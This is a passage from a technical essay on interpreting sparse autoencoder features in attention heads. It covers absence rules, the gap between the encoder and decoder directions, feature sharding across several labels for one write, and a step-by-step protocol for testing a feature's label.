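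Even when the rules fit, they are harder to interpret in later layers. In the first layer, an input feature corresponds to a token, so anyone can read the rule, but a rule in layer 9 refers to features of the residual stream that need their own labels.

### Absence rules and how common they are

One feature in the first head is active at "com" at the end of web addresses. Its main key is "://", which has a value score of 0.119. But "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" (0.097) than to "://" (0.079), and "twitter" has a value score of −0.007. The feature is inactive in "http://twitter.com".

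Someone reading the feature's strongest examples would see a list of web addresses and label the feature "end of a URL". The list wouldn't include the exceptions, because the feature is inactive on them. Adding random passages where the feature is inactive wouldn't help much, since few of them contain a Twitter address. The reader would have to look specifically for web addresses where the feature is inactive.

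The value score of "twitter" is only slightly negative, which suggests that the token suppresses the feature mostly by taking attention from "://". Suppose "://" normally gets 0.6 of the attention and contributes 0.6 × 0.119, or 0.071. With "twitter" present, suppose "://" gets 0.25 and "twitter" gets 0.5. The total falls to 0.026, and only 0.0035 of that drop comes from the negative value score. If the feature needs a total of 0.05 to become active, the drop is enough to turn it off.

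The head still writes some of the content of "://" in that case, at a little under half the usual strength, so an inactive feature doesn't show that the head wrote none of the content the feature stands for. The dictionary's threshold creates part of the absence rule, and a description of what the head wrote shouldn't include that part.

The paper gives three different figures for how common absence rules are. In the abstract, over a fourth of features have them "even as early as the first layer". In the introduction, which also mentions the first layer, over a third of skip-gram features have at least one distractor (a key like "twitter"). In the section on absence rules, most skip-gram features have one. That last figure may cover all layers, since absence rules become more common in higher layers, according to an appendix. The first two figures are harder to reconcile, unless "features"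 and "skip-gram features" are different groups. The main text and the appendix also describe slightly different ways of choosing the key and query when testing for distractors.

All three figures probably overstate how much absence rules matter, because the criterion is easy to meet. It requires only one input feature that attracts more attention than the main key and has a negative value score, however small. If three input features attract more attention than the main key, and each is equally likely to have a positive or negative value score, at least one has a negative score 88 percent of the time.

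The effect on real text is better evidence than the weights. Between 5 and 25 percent of examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and the feature was less active in them on average. When Friedman and colleagues inserted one to four copies of a distracting word before first-layer examples, activations fell further with each copy. So absence rules do affect these features, but the share of features with a distractor in the weights, whether a fourth, a third or a majority, isn't necessarily the share whose labels would often be wrong.

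### What triggers a feature and what it writes

The value scores use the encoder row, so the rules describe what triggers a feature. The feature contributes its decoder direction to the reconstructed write, and that direction can be quite different from the encoder row's.

Suppose a head's output has two dimensions and the head writes two kinds of content, along $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. To measure the first without interference from the second, the encoder row must be perpendicular to $d_2$:

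$$w_1 = (1, -1.33), \qquad w_1^\top d_1 = 1, \qquad w_1^\top d_2 = 0 .$$

This row has a cosine of only 0.6 with $d_1$, an angle of 53 degrees. The encoder works perfectly on outputs that contain only these two kinds of content. But on an output of (0, −1), which has no component along $d_1$, the feature still has an activation of 1.33, so the dictionary would indicate content that the head didn't write. Training discourages such mistakes only if the head produces outputs like this on the training text.

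Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder row that reads and a decoder vector that writes. They examined dictionaries for the residual stream, not head outputs, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. In the larger Gemma model, the cosine between the two vectors averaged about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama it was lower throughout. The two vectors may differ even more in a head's dictionary, because its features are more crowded and each encoder row has more interference to cancel.

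Liu and Deng interpreted the two sides of each feature without using any text. They compared the encoder vector with the model's token embeddings to find the tokens most likely to activate the feature, and the decoder vector with the model's unembedding to find the tokens the feature makes more likely. They counted a side as having a clear token meaning if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores strongly favoured a few tokens.

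By this standard, about a quarter of features in the Gemma models and 21 percent in Llama wrote something with a clear token meaning. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs, and stricter or looser ones moved the larger Gemma model's share between 10 and 50 percent. The pattern across layers was more stable. In Llama, many early features had a clear token meaning on the encoder side, but almost none had one on the decoder side. In late layers this was reversed. An early Llama feature can therefore have an accurate label for what triggers it even when what it writes has no clear token meaning.

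The equivalent calculation for what a head writes is to multiply the feature's direction by $W_O$ and then by the unembedding. The direction in the residual stream that triggers the feature is $W_V^\top w$. Comparing this direction with token embeddings makes most sense in early layers, where the source vector still resembles an embedding.

Liu and Deng tested what a feature writes by setting it to zero and letting the rest of the computation run. For features with a clear token meaning, the score of the top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison feature changed it by about 0.02 to 0.13. This test can't confirm a claim about the encoder, because removing what a feature writes doesn't show what activates it.

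The comparison also exaggerates the difference. The researchers matched the two features by the length of their decoder vectors, but not by how active they were. They tested each labelled feature where it was most active, while the comparison feature only had to be active at the same position. The labelled feature's write was therefore probably much larger. A fairer control would remove a vector as long as the labelled feature's write.

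Features without a clear token meaning can still have a use. Liu and Deng found features whose directions strongly influence where heads in the next layer attend. In at least 93 percent of pairs, removing such a feature changed the predicted head's attention pattern far more than removing a comparison feature did, though the matching had the same weakness. If a head writes a feature like this, an accurate label would have to mention what it makes later heads attend to, which a list of tokens would not do.

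### Several labels for one write

Two features with different labels can also write nearly the same thing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls this feature sharding. The features have similar decoder directions, but their encoders differ, so they activate in different contexts.

Zhang and Wang's example comes from Pythia-160M. One feature is active around "the", and another around possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. The two features' encoder vectors had a cosine of 0.21, while their decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction at the same strength to prompts where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the token "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. Someone reading the labels would count two kinds of content,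 but adding either direction had almost the same effect, with a cosine of 0.94 between the two effects.

Zhang and Wang also tested how well labels predict a feature's strength. A language model wrote a label of at most 15 words from 20 strong examples, then used it to rank three new passages by activation. Tests that check only whether a feature is active can't detect a label that mixes up strong and moderate activations. In a check with 80 artificial features, the ranking test always scored the correct label above one with strong and moderate activations swapped, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22 features.

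The study covered more than 600 dictionaries. Labels for the quarter of features with the largest share of activation ordered all three passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the other features. Guessing would give 17 percent. The difference persisted when the researchers allowed longer labels on a subset of dictionaries. The dominant features also had a typical rate of near-duplicate directions 1.64 times the average for active features. So the features a researcher meets most often seem to have slightly worse labels and more duplicates than the others.

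It isn't clear how far these results apply to attention. One appendix lists dictionaries for the attention outputs of all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, in two sizes, but a later passage describes that family as residual-stream dictionaries. In either case, each of them covers a whole layer, and none of the dictionaries listed is for a single head. The main results also don't separate attention outputs from other locations.

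Sharding could easily occur in a head's dictionary, because the head's output is a weighted average over the tokens it attends to. A head that attends mostly to "If" may also attend a little to a comma in some sentences and to a name in others. The dictionary could learn a separate feature for each mixture, all with directions close to that of "If". Researchers can detect this by comparing the features' directions after the output matrix.

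### A protocol for testing a label

Before testing a label for a feature in one head, a researcher should write down what the label claims about each of the four things it could describe. For example, the label "Active at 'then', reads 'If', writes that an 'If' came earlier" makes three claims, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

In a held-out prediction test, someone who has seen only the label predicts the feature's activation on new text. The test should include weak activations and passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. The researcher should estimate precision on text where the feature occurs at its natural rate. This test rules out labels that fit only the examples they were based on, and it can reveal absence rules. It doesn't show what the head wrote, because a label could predict activations perfectly by describing only what the encoder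 responds to.

Next, the researcher should split the feature's activation by source token and by the features at that token. If the feature is labeled as reading "If", most of its activation should come from that token. This rules out the possibility that "If" merely tends to appear in the same passages. Checking the features at the source also avoids crediting the head with content that was already there. If a feature for sarcasm was already active at the source, the label should describe the head as copying information about sarcasm.

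**Ablation in that head alone.** The researcher should then remove only this feature's part of the head's write:

$$W_O z_i \;\to\; W_O z_i - f(z_i)\, W_O d .$$

The test removes one feature from the head's output and leaves the remaining features, the part the dictionary missed and the other heads unchanged. With a layer dictionary, $d$ would be only the head's own slice of the feature's direction, since removing the whole feature would also remove what other heads wrote. The control is to remove a different vector of the same length, taken from the same head's write subspace. If removing the feature has a larger effect than the control, and the effect is the one expected from the label, this rules out a feature that describes the head's output but makes no difference to the model. If removing the feature has no effect, backup heads may have compensated, so the test should be repeated with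 later heads held fixed.

As a baseline, researchers should put random directions in the head's output space, and the directions found by PCA, through the same labelling and prediction test. This is especially important for heads with one simple job. If a head attends almost entirely to "If" in one kind of sentence and writes almost nothing elsewhere, its output in those sentences points in nearly the same direction each time. About half of all random directions would have a positive dot product with that output and so be active in the same contexts. A random direction could then earn the label "conditionals" and a good prediction score. Comparing a feature's score with the baseline shows whether the score is evidence for that particular direction or just reflects the head's behaviour as a whole.

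Finally, the researcher should retrain the dictionary from several random seeds and look for a feature with a similar write direction and similar activations. Zhang and Wang cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that dictionaries trained from different seeds shared only about 30 percent of their features. If the feature returns each time, it isn't an accident of one training run, but it could still result from a bias that affects every run, such as the over-splitting that Makelov and colleagues found. To check for over-splitting, the researcher would compare the feature's write with those of its nearest neighbours and repeat the ablation on the whole group.
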